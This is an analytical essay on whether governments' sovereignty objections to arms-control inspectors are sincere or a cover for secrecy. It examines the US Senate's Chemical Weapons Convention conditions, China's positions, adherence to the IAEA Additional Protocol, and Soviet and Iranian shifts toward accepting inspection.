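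Sovereignty cost is the control a government believes it loses when an outside body gains authority over matters inside its territory. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat it as one of several costs that governments weigh against the benefits of an agreement. They argue that it is highest when outsiders gain a say in a state's relations with its own citizens or territory, as inspectors may. Negotiators can reduce the cost through managed access, or offer something in return, such as reactor technology.

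As a political doctrine, sovereignty is a general principle about how states should treat each other. Examples include China's principle of non-interference and the American insistence that no treaty can override the Constitution. A government that sincerely holds such a doctrine can be expected to stand by it even when offered a good bargain.

A government can also invoke the doctrine of sovereignty to protect secrets, without revealing which site it is worried about. Outsiders can't observe its motives, but they can check its conduct in several ways.

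Comparing a state's behavior across treaties can help show whether its sovereignty objection is sincere. A sincere objector should resist similar access under chemical, nuclear and conventional arms agreements, even where it has nothing to hide. If it admits inspectors to harmless sites and mentions sovereignty only at sensitive ones, secrecy better explains its objection.

Another test is whether the government accepts the same access when it is reciprocal. Many sovereignty doctrines rest on the equality of states, so a government that objects to unequal treatment should be willing to accept inspectors on equal terms. A government with secrets has less reason to, since inspecting a rival doesn't make its own secrets safer. However, accepting reciprocal access is weaker evidence than refusing it, because a government may have secrets but want information about its rival more, as both superpowers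 did under the INF Treaty.

How a government treats its own officials also helps show whether its objection to inspectors is sincere. If its police and safety inspectors need a judge's permission to enter a factory, a similar rule for foreign inspectors is probably not an excuse to keep them out.

### The Senate's conditions on chemical inspections

The United States is a good case for these checks because it wrote its objections into public law. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. The Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the U.S. Senate (1997) instead attached 28 conditions that bind the president. One of them asserts the Senate's right to make reservations despite the ban.

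Another condition provides that nothing in the Convention requires or authorises any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". International bodies therefore have no role in deciding whether an American constitutional objection is valid.

The Senate also required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a financial loss, the head of the inspectorate would have to waive the inspector's legal immunity. Otherwise, the United States would generally withhold half its annual contribution to the organisation until the company was satisfied.

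Congress wrote the main limits on inspectors into law in October 1998. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also lets the president refuse a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security. Congress added this power in the same law, though it was not among the Senate's conditions.

| American rule | How it fits the Convention |
|---|---|
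| A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses consent | The Convention allows for constitutional rules on searches, but a state may not use them to hide a violation |
| No sample may leave the country for analysis | The Convention provides for analysis at approved laboratories, which may be abroad |
| The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds | The Convention gives the host of a challenge inspection no right to refuse it |

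### Warrants and private property

The warrant rule comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business whose owner objects. Inspectors can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan, without having to show that the owner has probably broken the law. The Senate required a similar administrative warrant for routine chemical inspections.

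Challenge inspections require a criminal warrant, which is harder to get. The government must show a judge probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring, and must provide the accusing state's evidence or reasons. The warrant must specify the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine and the samples they may take.

This could cause trouble because the accusation might rest on foreign intelligence that the accuser doesn't want to show an American court, or on suspicions that justify a visit but fall short of probable cause. The judge would also have to decide within the Convention's 108-hour limit for admitting inspectors. But most owners might consent, in which case the government needs no warrant.

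Other rules protect companies from their own government as well as from foreigners. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team, but officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, so a company doesn't have to worry that a chemical weapons inspection will turn into a pollution investigation. Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it. The president can also object to individual inspectors, and courts may not review those objections.

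Companies can also claim compensation from the government for trade secrets lost through inspections. The U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* set out the rules. That bill did not become law, but Congress enacted the rules in 1998, and they are now in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*. A company only has to make an initial case that inspectors took or revealed its secrets without authorisation, and the government then has to disprove it. Inspectors whose conduct makes the government liable face at least ten years of sanctions, including a freeze on their assets.

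### Opponents, industry and the supporters' reply

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber, 1994), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued against the treaty. Rebarber argued that inspectors would impose heavy costs on American companies, including some that only used fertilisers or pesticides, but would not catch a government determined to cheat. Rebarber instead proposed a new treaty, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would let the United States keep chemical weapons as a deterrent and exempt it from intrusive inspections.

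Rebarber's two complaints about inspection partly conflict, because inspectors would probably need more access to catch more cheats. The complaints are compatible only if the United States can stay outside the system. The proposal to exempt it suggests that the objection was more to inspection of Americans than to inspection in general.

American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Rebarber recounts that they later dropped this demand and accepted a British proposal for managed access. Soviet policy helps explain the change. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal, which meant that the United States might really have to open its own secret sites.

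Amy Smithson gave the supporters' reply in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), while Congress was still debating the law. She argued that a presidential right of refusal would contradict the treaty and that other governments would copy it when the United States wanted to inspect them. Inspectors carry their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but in a disputed case a laboratory's analysis could be decisive. Russia was already trying to exempt former chemical weapons plants it had converted to civilian use.

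Smithson also pointed out that the organisations with the most secrets to lose, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry, had all accepted the Convention's inspection rules. The industry also had a commercial reason to support the Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Companies' property rights did limit inspection, but mainly because politicians invoked them, not because the industry as a whole resisted.

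Supporters lost the argument in Congress. It is hard to say whether their prediction was right, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so no president had to decide whether to refuse one. The American exemptions may have discouraged requests, but governments had other reasons not to make them, including the risk of accusing another state and finding nothing.

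### Was the American objection sincere?

The warrant rule probably reflects sincere constitutional doctrine, because American officials face similar limits when they search American businesses. It also allows inspection if the evidence is strong enough. The ban on sending samples abroad and the president's power to refuse inspections have no such basis in ordinary search law. They seem to be meant more to protect commercial and military secrets, and to reflect distrust of an international inspectorate.

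Congress allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection in the United States. This power also fails the reciprocity test, because the Senate had already directed the president to seek an urgent challenge inspection of any state whose suspected violation threatened American security.

The American record across treaties is mixed. The United States let Soviet inspectors live beside a missile plant in Utah in return for equal access to a Soviet missile factory. That is hard to reconcile with a general objection to foreigners at sensitive sites. The chemical treaty offered a more diffuse benefit, and it let an international organisation's inspectors visit thousands of private companies. The balance of benefits and drawbacks in each treaty seems to explain the difference better than doctrine about sovereignty does.

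### How democratic institutions can keep inspectors out

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one. To win the last few votes, a president has to bargain with senators who are much more sceptical than average, and in 1997 the concessions included the 28 conditions. After ratification, Congress took another eighteen months to pass a law implementing the treaty, and until then American companies had no legal rules for reporting their chemicals or receiving routine inspectors.

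These obstacles come from particular institutions, not from democracy itself. In many parliamentary democracies, a treaty needs only an ordinary majority, which the government usually controls. The American case also gives some support to the theory that democracies make more credible promises, because American officials find it difficult to quietly evade a rule that binds them. But the same institutions can also narrow what the country promises in the first place.

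Comparing laws also makes democracies look more resistant to inspection than they may be in practice. The United States had to publish its power to refuse inspectors, whereas a government that doesn't answer to independent courts can delay inspectors' entry without passing a law. A fair comparison would therefore look at how each state treats inspectors as well as its laws.

### China: chemical plants and nuclear tests

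Non-interference in other states' internal affairs is one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India agreed in 1954. The principle allows inspection, since inspectors a state has invited are not interfering. But it gives China a reason to insist on limited powers for inspectors, strict equality and safeguards against politically motivated accusations.

China had reason to be suspicious of such accusations. In 1993, the year the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, American officials alleged that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed Saudi officials, with American technical advisers, to search the ship in a Saudi port, and they found none of the chemicals. China protested that the United States had behaved like a self-appointed world policeman, and Chinese officials and commentators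 have cited the incident ever since.

During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, China wanted tighter limits on challenge inspections. When it signed, it warned that members must not abuse such inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. But it accepted a "red light" rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it.

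China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and declared former chemical weapons production plants. Smithson reported that international inspectors had visited and mothballed them within months. China's large chemical industry has since received hundreds of routine inspections. China also stood to gain from the Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy, under international verification, the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

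China took a harder line on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It insisted on a "green light" rule, under which an inspection needs the Executive Council's approval. A late draft set the threshold at a simple majority of the Council's 51 members, or 26 votes, but China got it raised to 30 in the last weeks of the talks.

China also tried to stop members from using their own intelligence to justify an inspection, arguing that only a few countries had advanced satellites and sensors. The final text let members use information from national technical means if they had collected it in line with international law. The dispute is hard to interpret because each side's principles matched its interests. The United States had the best satellites and wanted to use them, while China had fewer and faced closer scrutiny of its test site.

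China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, where the Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty has never entered into force, so no state has been able to request an inspection under it. China does host stations in the treaty's global monitoring network, although the first was certified only in late 2016.

The difference between the two treaties is evidence against a uniform doctrine of non-interference. The principle applies equally to chemical plants and nuclear test sites, but China accepted easier inspection of chemical plants. Secrecy explains the difference better. China had declared that it had stopped producing chemical weapons, but its small nuclear arsenal depended partly on concealment to survive an attack. China still refrains from formal talks on nuclear arms control and transparency. According to the Nuclear Weapons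 Ban Monitor (2026), China holds that transparency should take full account of national conditions.

China also accepted reciprocal military inspections under a 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which limited forces within 100 kilometres of their common borders. This is consistent with a doctrine based on equality, though troops near a border are less sensitive than nuclear weapons. Overall, the doctrine seems to have influenced the voting rules and types of evidence China demanded, but the amount of access it would accept seems to have depended more on the sensitivity of the site.

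### A "sovereign decision"

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a wider test of these arguments, because nearly every state has had to decide whether to accept it. The agency introduced it in 1997 in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but its members disagree over whether that obligation includes the Protocol.

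Many Western governments argue that the IAEA's Additional Protocol should be universal. According to *Verification implications of the 2010 NPT review* (2018), they reason that without the Protocol, the IAEA cannot conclude that all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, remains in peaceful use. Many non-aligned states resisted making it universal in 2010, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016). They wanted the nuclear-armed states to make more progress on disarmament.

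A United Nations (2010) committee paper described joining the Protocol as the "sovereign decision of any State" but added that the Protocol is a legal obligation once in force. The same wording appeared in the review section of the conference's Final Document. According to a footnote in United Nations (2010), that section was the conference president's own account of the discussions. It therefore carries less weight than the action plan, which the members adopted by consensus and which encouraged all states to join the Protocol.

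"Sovereign decision" here means only that a state isn't legally bound by the Protocol unless it has consented to it. Some governments have turned this into a broader doctrine. According to a United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, one group of states warned that the IAEA would damage its credibility if it tried to turn voluntary measures into legal obligations.

The draft outcome document of the NPT Review Conference moved in their direction in 2026. The first draft called a safeguards agreement combined with the Additional Protocol the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both. According to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), later drafts dropped that phrase and described joining the Protocol as a "voluntary, sovereign decision". The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, this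 time largely because of a dispute over naming Iran.

### Who has joined and who has not

Most states have joined the Protocol despite this argument. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 138 of the 188 non-nuclear-armed states with a Protocol in force at the end of 2025, one more than a year earlier. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That brought the total to at least 140, or 74%.

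The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives a higher figure of 144 for June 2025 because it includes six nuclear-armed states, whose obligations are much lighter. The five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) chose which civilian facilities and material to place under safeguards, and their Protocols are also limited. The US Protocol, for example, lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance. India, the sixth, also has a limited Protocol, while Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have none.

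This inequality gives some force to objections based on sovereign equality. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspectors throughout their civilian nuclear industry, while nuclear-armed countries can keep their most important nuclear sites closed. The objection isn't necessarily a pretext, though it applies to some holdouts more than others.

Non-nuclear-armed states with nuclear facilities are more likely to have joined than those without, which is the opposite of what we would expect if states simply disliked having more to inspect. At the end of 2025, 54 of the 64 states with facilities (84%) had a Protocol in force, compared with 68% of the other 124. Many of those 124 are very small and may see little urgency in preparing an agreement about an industry they don't have.

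The ten holdouts with facilities are Algeria, Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Argentina and Brazil have a joint inspection agency, and Brazil also has naval secrets to protect. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from 2016 but stopped in 2021.

Egyptian governments have refused to take on further obligations, mainly arguing that they should not do so while Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This looks like a sincere demand for equal treatment, since Egypt has pressed for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons for decades. But secrecy may also have been a motive. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and experiments, though it found no sign of a weapons programme.

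Saudi Arabia's position seems to stem more from its rivalry with Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did, and refusing the Protocol keeps that option a little more open. However, Saudi Arabia has accepted closer scrutiny by giving up an arrangement that exempted it from many routine safeguards because it had so little nuclear material. The IAEA recorded the change in its report for the year to June 2025.

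Syria had a more obvious reason for secrecy. In 2007, Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. A government hiding such a project would be unlikely to give inspectors wider access, whatever it believed about sovereignty.

Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia have signed the Protocol but not brought it into force, which suggests delay more than opposition in principle. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the agency's board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018. Malaysia signed in 2005 and has attributed the delay to the need for new domestic legislation. Such explanations are plausible for a few years but less convincing as the delay grows.

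### American leadership

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues instead that states adhere to nuclear non-proliferation agreements largely because the United States has spent decades persuading them to. Countries with close political, economic and military ties to the American-led order tend to join early and need little persuasion. Those with weaker ties may need stronger incentives or pressure, and the United States doesn't always think the effort worthwhile.

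On this account, a government's doctrine of sovereignty matters less than what the United States can offer or withhold. The United Arab Emirates, for example, wanted American nuclear cooperation for its first power reactors. Its 2009 agreement with the United States made the Additional Protocol a condition of American exports, and the UAE brought the Protocol into force the following year. The UAE is an autocracy and had a new nuclear industry to protect, but it valued American cooperation more than limiting inspectors' access.

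The argument also helps explain why states with nuclear facilities have joined at a higher rate. They often need foreign fuel, equipment or training, and the United States and other suppliers have more reason to press them. Small states without facilities need less from nuclear suppliers and attract less attention.

Cuba is harder to explain, because it brought a Protocol into force in 2004 despite decades of American sanctions. Egypt is also difficult, because it receives large amounts of American military aid and still refuses. Gibbons's argument can explain Egypt's refusal if Washington has cared more about Egypt's help with other regional problems than about the Protocol. But that makes the theory harder to test, because any refusal could mean that the United States didn't press hard enough. A better test would measure American pressure separately, for example from diplomatic records,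 and then check whether countries that faced more of it joined sooner than similar countries that faced less.

Besides the United States, the European Union and Japan promote the Protocol, and the IAEA helps states prepare for it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists ten states that have brought a Protocol into force since 2017 and have signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States opposes that treaty, so American influence does not easily explain both choices.

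### Do the holdouts divide by regime type?

The 46 states that had only a safeguards agreement at the end of 2025 have a mix of regime types. About fifteen are clearly autocracies, including Belarus, Laos and Qatar, and at least as many are small democracies, such as Barbados, Samoa and San Marino. Cuba, Eritrea, Turkmenistan and Vietnam, all autocracies, have accepted the Protocol.

The result is different if the comparison covers only states with nuclear facilities, which have more at stake. Seven of the ten holdouts are clearly autocracies, two are democracies, and indices disagree about Malaysia. Autocracies are probably a minority of the 64 states with facilities. If they made up a third, or about 21, roughly 33% of them would have refused, compared with about 7% of the rest. The one-third share is an assumption, but the gap would still be large if the true share were somewhat higher.

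These figures support the popular expectation better than most of the statistical studies do, but they don't show that autocracy causes refusal. Two-thirds of the autocracies with facilities have accepted the Protocol, including Jordan, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the Emirates.

Five of the seven autocratic holdouts are also in the Middle East and North Africa, where Israel's arsenal and the rivalry between Iran and its neighbours give governments other reasons to refuse. Outside that region, the clear cases are two autocracies, Belarus and Venezuela, and two democracies, Argentina and Brazil. Autocracies outside the region may still refuse at a higher rate, because fewer of them have nuclear facilities, but four countries are too few to tell. Democracies are also more likely to have close ties to the United States, so even a comparison of states with similar nuclear industries would have to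 account for dependence on American support as well as security threats.

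## How political change at home opens the door to inspectors

Comparisons between countries can't explain why the same country refuses inspectors in one decade and admits them in another. The Soviet Union was a one-party state in 1963, when it refused to allow more than three inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests. It was still a one-party state in 1987, when it signed the INF Treaty, which allowed on-site inspections, and it didn't hold competitive national elections until 1989. Iran has changed its policy more often. It began applying the Additional Protocol in 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021, all under the same supreme leader.

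Regime type, legal tradition and a long-standing doctrine of sovereignty may affect how willing a state is, on average, to admit inspectors. But they changed little during these reversals, so something else must explain when the reversals happened.

### How upheaval in one state affects its rivals

In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman argues that domestic political volatility makes arms control more likely. Volatility here means significant changes in a state's political conditions that could lead to a new foreign policy, such as a new leader, a different cabinet or serious public unrest. Foreign governments often can't tell whether policy will change, and Vaynman argues that this uncertainty alone is enough to have that effect, even when nobody knows whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

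The argument depends on how likely a government thinks it is that its rival has strong reasons to cheat. The government is most uncertain when it puts the chance at 50%, and confident when it puts it at 10% or 90%. Upheaval in the rival state moves a confident estimate towards 50%, usually without crossing it, so a government that saw its rival as an enemy still thinks it more likely to be an enemy than a friend.

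How states respond to this uncertainty depends on how much they trusted each other before. States that trusted each other may have relied on informal understandings, because monitoring costs money and seemed unnecessary. When they become less sure of each other, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of data. States that expected to be cheated had no agreement at all, but once they are less sure the other side would cheat, a deal may be worth the risk, though only with intensive verification.

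A calculation with invented numbers shows how both paths can follow from the same reasoning. Suppose a government gains 10 from mutual restraint if its rival is honest. If the rival cheats, the government loses 11 under an informal understanding, 6 under a lightly monitored agreement and 1 under an intensively monitored one, because earlier detection limits the damage. Light monitoring reduces the payoff by 1 and intensive monitoring by 3, including the value of any secrets the inspectors learn. Competing without restraint has a payoff of 0. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, the expected payoff of an intensively monitored agreement is 10(1 − p) − p − 3.

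| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 | Informal understanding |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | Light monitoring |
| 0.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Intensive monitoring |
| 0.9 | −8.9 | −5.4 | −2.9 | Compete |

Upheaval that raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 leads to a hedge, and upheaval that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 leads to a risky deal with inspectors. A smaller drop, from 0.9 to 0.7, changes nothing, because even a deal with intensive monitoring would then be worth −0.7. Uncertainty also doesn't lead to a deal if inspectors would see too much. If the loss from intensive monitoring were 4 instead of 3, the deal at 0.6 would be worth −0.6, and the government would keep competing.

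The hedging path, in which friendly states sign because they have become more worried, is the better test of the theory because it is harder to explain by optimism. A government that expects the worst of an enemy becomes more hopeful whenever it becomes less certain, so an agreement after a change of leader may only reflect optimism about the new leader.

Vaynman treats the Lahore Declaration of 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of missile tests, as a hedge of this kind. Relations between the two countries had improved modestly in the 1990s, and both had recently changed governments. However, both had also tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which gave them a reason to exchange warnings whoever was in office.

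### Three centuries of agreements

Vaynman identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. This count uses a broad definition that includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as negotiated treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

The statistical analysis compares pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. To measure volatility, Vaynman used the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which records events such as cabinet changes, demonstrations, riots and general strikes for each country and year. The analysis uses positions estimated from UN votes to help gauge how cooperative two states already were. It also accounts for other possible causes, including the balance of power, satellite surveillance and whether both states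 are democracies.

Vaynman (2014), the doctoral dissertation behind the book, finds that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely between 1816 and 2007, after controlling for other causes. The type of monitoring also depended on the states' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts.

These results support the theory, but they don't mean that a new leader will usually bring an agreement. Arms control agreements are rare. If a pair of rivals had a 1% chance of signing one in a normal year, volatility could double that chance and still leave a 98% chance of no agreement. Multilateral treaties are also awkward to study with data on pairs of states, because one treaty with many members can appear as thousands of pairs. And UN votes began only in 1946, so they can't be used to measure how friendly two states were in the 19th century.

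Vaynman's theory also mainly explains why a state that sees its rival changing would want an agreement and how much monitoring it would demand. It explains less about why the changing state would let inspectors in.

### Soviet refusals

The Soviet Union is the main test case for this because it resisted on-site inspection for four decades and then accepted it within about two years. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest, with no veto over punishment for violations. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban nuclear weapons first and arrange controls afterwards, while his government was secretly building its own bomb.

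The Soviet Union never refused inspection entirely. In 1947 it offered periodic inspection of nuclear mines and plants, though Western governments thought the inspectors' proposed powers too weak. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, it suggested posting observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields to give warning of a surprise attack. Neither proposal led to an agreement.

The longest dispute was over a ban on nuclear tests, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain began negotiating in 1958. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By 1960 the United States was asking for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union was offering three, but it withdrew that offer in late 1961.

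In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections a year, believing American officials had indicated that this would be enough. President Kennedy replied that there had been a misunderstanding. The United States wanted eight to ten, and later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors.

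The two sides were only four inspections a year apart, but a full ban faced other obstacles. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven inspections too few, and negotiators had not settled how large an area inspectors could search or how they would travel. Khrushchev's deeper objection was the fear of exposure at the centre of the transparency–security trade-off. He explained in his memoirs that inspectors crossing the country would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. This fear would have applied to three inspections almost as much as to seven.

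### Acceptance under Gorbachev

Soviet policy on inspection had begun to soften before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provided for American observers at some of the largest blasts, although it did not take effect until 1990. In February 1984 the Soviet Union accepted in principle that inspectors could stay continuously at plants where states destroyed chemical weapons. A year later it agreed to let the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear facilities.

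Gorbachev went much further. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 and offered on-site inspection to verify it. That summer, Soviet scientists let a private American group install seismometers near the main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. In September, 35 states meeting in Stockholm each agreed to accept up to three short-notice inspections a year of military activities on its territory, with no right of refusal. The chief of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, had opposed this, but the leadership overruled him and sent him to Stockholm to announce the change.

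The talks on intermediate-range missiles started in 1981, broke down in November 1983 when American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and resumed in 1985. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement also limit American missile defences. Three months later a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane past Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister.

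As in the chemical weapons talks, Soviet acceptance made the United States more cautious. When the Soviet Union asked for the same access to American bases and private factories that American negotiators had proposed for Soviet sites, the United States reduced its demands. In September 1987, Vaynman recounts, officials met President Reagan and argued over how much verification to require and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The following February, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues discussing a further treaty that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted against the effect on American security.

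### The INF Treaty's inspection rules

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It provided for several types of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Count missiles and launchers at declared sites soon after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles |
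| Close-out | Confirm that banned activity had stopped at a site |
| Short-notice | Check present and former declared sites, up to 20 times a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five |
| Continuous | Watch the exits of one missile factory in each country |

For a short-notice inspection, the visiting state gave at least 16 hours' warning that a team was coming but did not say where it wanted to go. The team named the site between four and 24 hours after reaching the point of entry. The host then had one hour to stop moving missiles and related equipment out of the site, and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors had 24 hours at the site, which could be extended by up to eight hours if the host agreed.

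These rules left little time to hide a missile at a declared site, but they gave inspectors no right to search undeclared sites. Missile factories were also exempt from short-notice visits. The factory at Votkinsk needed continuous monitoring because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it no longer had the right under the treaty to send inspectors. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

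### Why Soviet policy changed

One explanation is Gorbachev's "new thinking", the belief that the Soviet Union could not become safer by making its rivals feel less safe. By that logic, openness was useful in itself because it reassured the West. This explains why Gorbachev opened the test site to American scientists, whose government was still testing and had promised nothing in return. It also fits the timing, since Gorbachev had publicly accepted inspection by January 1986, well before negotiators worked out the terms of the INF Treaty.

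Economic pressure gave Gorbachev another reason to seek agreements. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, and the price of oil, a major export, collapsed in 1986. But growth was also slow under Brezhnev, whose government built more missiles and kept inspectors out. The INF Treaty saved little money directly, since the Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles it destroyed. Economic trouble probably made a less costly rivalry attractive but did not determine how much inspection Soviet leaders would accept.

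Some Americans instead credit Reagan's military build-up. The missiles that arrived in Europe in 1983 gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for, but it first responded by walking out of the talks.

Volatility is more convincing as an explanation of American behaviour. Reagan's officials had expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and Gorbachev's rise made them less sure that it would. If inspectors could watch what Soviet factories produced, the officials did not have to decide whether Gorbachev was sincere.

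The evidence is thinner on the Soviet side. Vaynman cites a December 1986 memo in which Gorbachev's advisers discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Republicans' losses in that year's midterm election and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and concluded that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether the United States was becoming more serious about restraint, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. The scandal broke in November 1986, after the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Stockholm, so American volatility can't explain the original change in Soviet policy.

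The earlier Soviet successions are a bigger difficulty for the theory. Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985, yet only the last of these changes led to an agreement. Vaynman distinguishes Gorbachev's rise from the others by the wider shake-up of leadership and policy that followed. Gorbachev did replace far more of the senior leadership than his two predecessors had, including Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years. But if a succession counts as volatile only when the new leader brings in reformers, the theory is close to the claim that the new leader's ideas matter.

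On balance, Gorbachev's new thinking best explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, and uncertainty best explains why the United States demanded so much verification and then signed. A different Soviet leader facing the same economy and the same American missiles could have kept inspectors out, as Andropov and Chernenko largely did. Uncertainty would deserve more weight if documents showed that Soviet leaders agreed to inspection mainly because they had become less sure of American intentions.

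Sceptics of arms control argue that treaties follow a thaw in relations instead of causing one, and that they offer little protection against a determined enemy. Dodge (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, belongs to this tradition and criticises agreements that fall short of their promise and leave the West less secure. The INF Treaty partly supports the sceptics, since it succeeded while relations were improving and collapsed after they had soured. But in 1987 nobody knew the Cold War was about to end, and the inspections helped both governments act before they were sure of each other.

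### Iran's election and the 2015 deal

Iran is a useful second test because it kept both its system of government and its ideological hostility to the United States. After an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. Its chief negotiator at the time was Hassan Rouhani, a cleric who favoured better relations with the West. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's board referred the country to the UN Security Council. The hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had become president six months earlier.

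Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to end Iran's isolation. He appointed Mohammad Javad Zarif, an experienced diplomat who had spent years in the United States, as foreign minister. By November they had reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The full deal followed in July 2015.

Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and stockpile in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA would monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. The deal allowed 24 days to resolve disputes between Iran and the agency over access to suspicious sites. An eight-member commission that included Iran could order access by five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an inspection. Iran thus let other countries vote on access to its territory, although it only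 had to admit inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans.

Vaynman presents the deal as a bargain between unequal powers that new Iranian leadership helped make possible. The speed of the interim agreement supports this, but the effect of Rouhani's election is hard to separate from other causes. American and Iranian officials were already meeting secretly in Oman before he won. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half since 2011. The Obama administration had also become willing to accept some uranium enrichment in Iran, which its predecessor had opposed.

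Unrest can also wreck an agreement, as it did in Iran in 2009. Millions of Iranians protested after the disputed presidential election that June. In October, Iranian negotiators provisionally agreed to send most of the country's enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The plan failed after politicians from several factions attacked it, including Mir Hossein Mousavi, the opposition candidate whose supporters had joined the protests. The unrest may have made the government more interested in a deal, but it also left President Ahmadinejad too weak to defend one.

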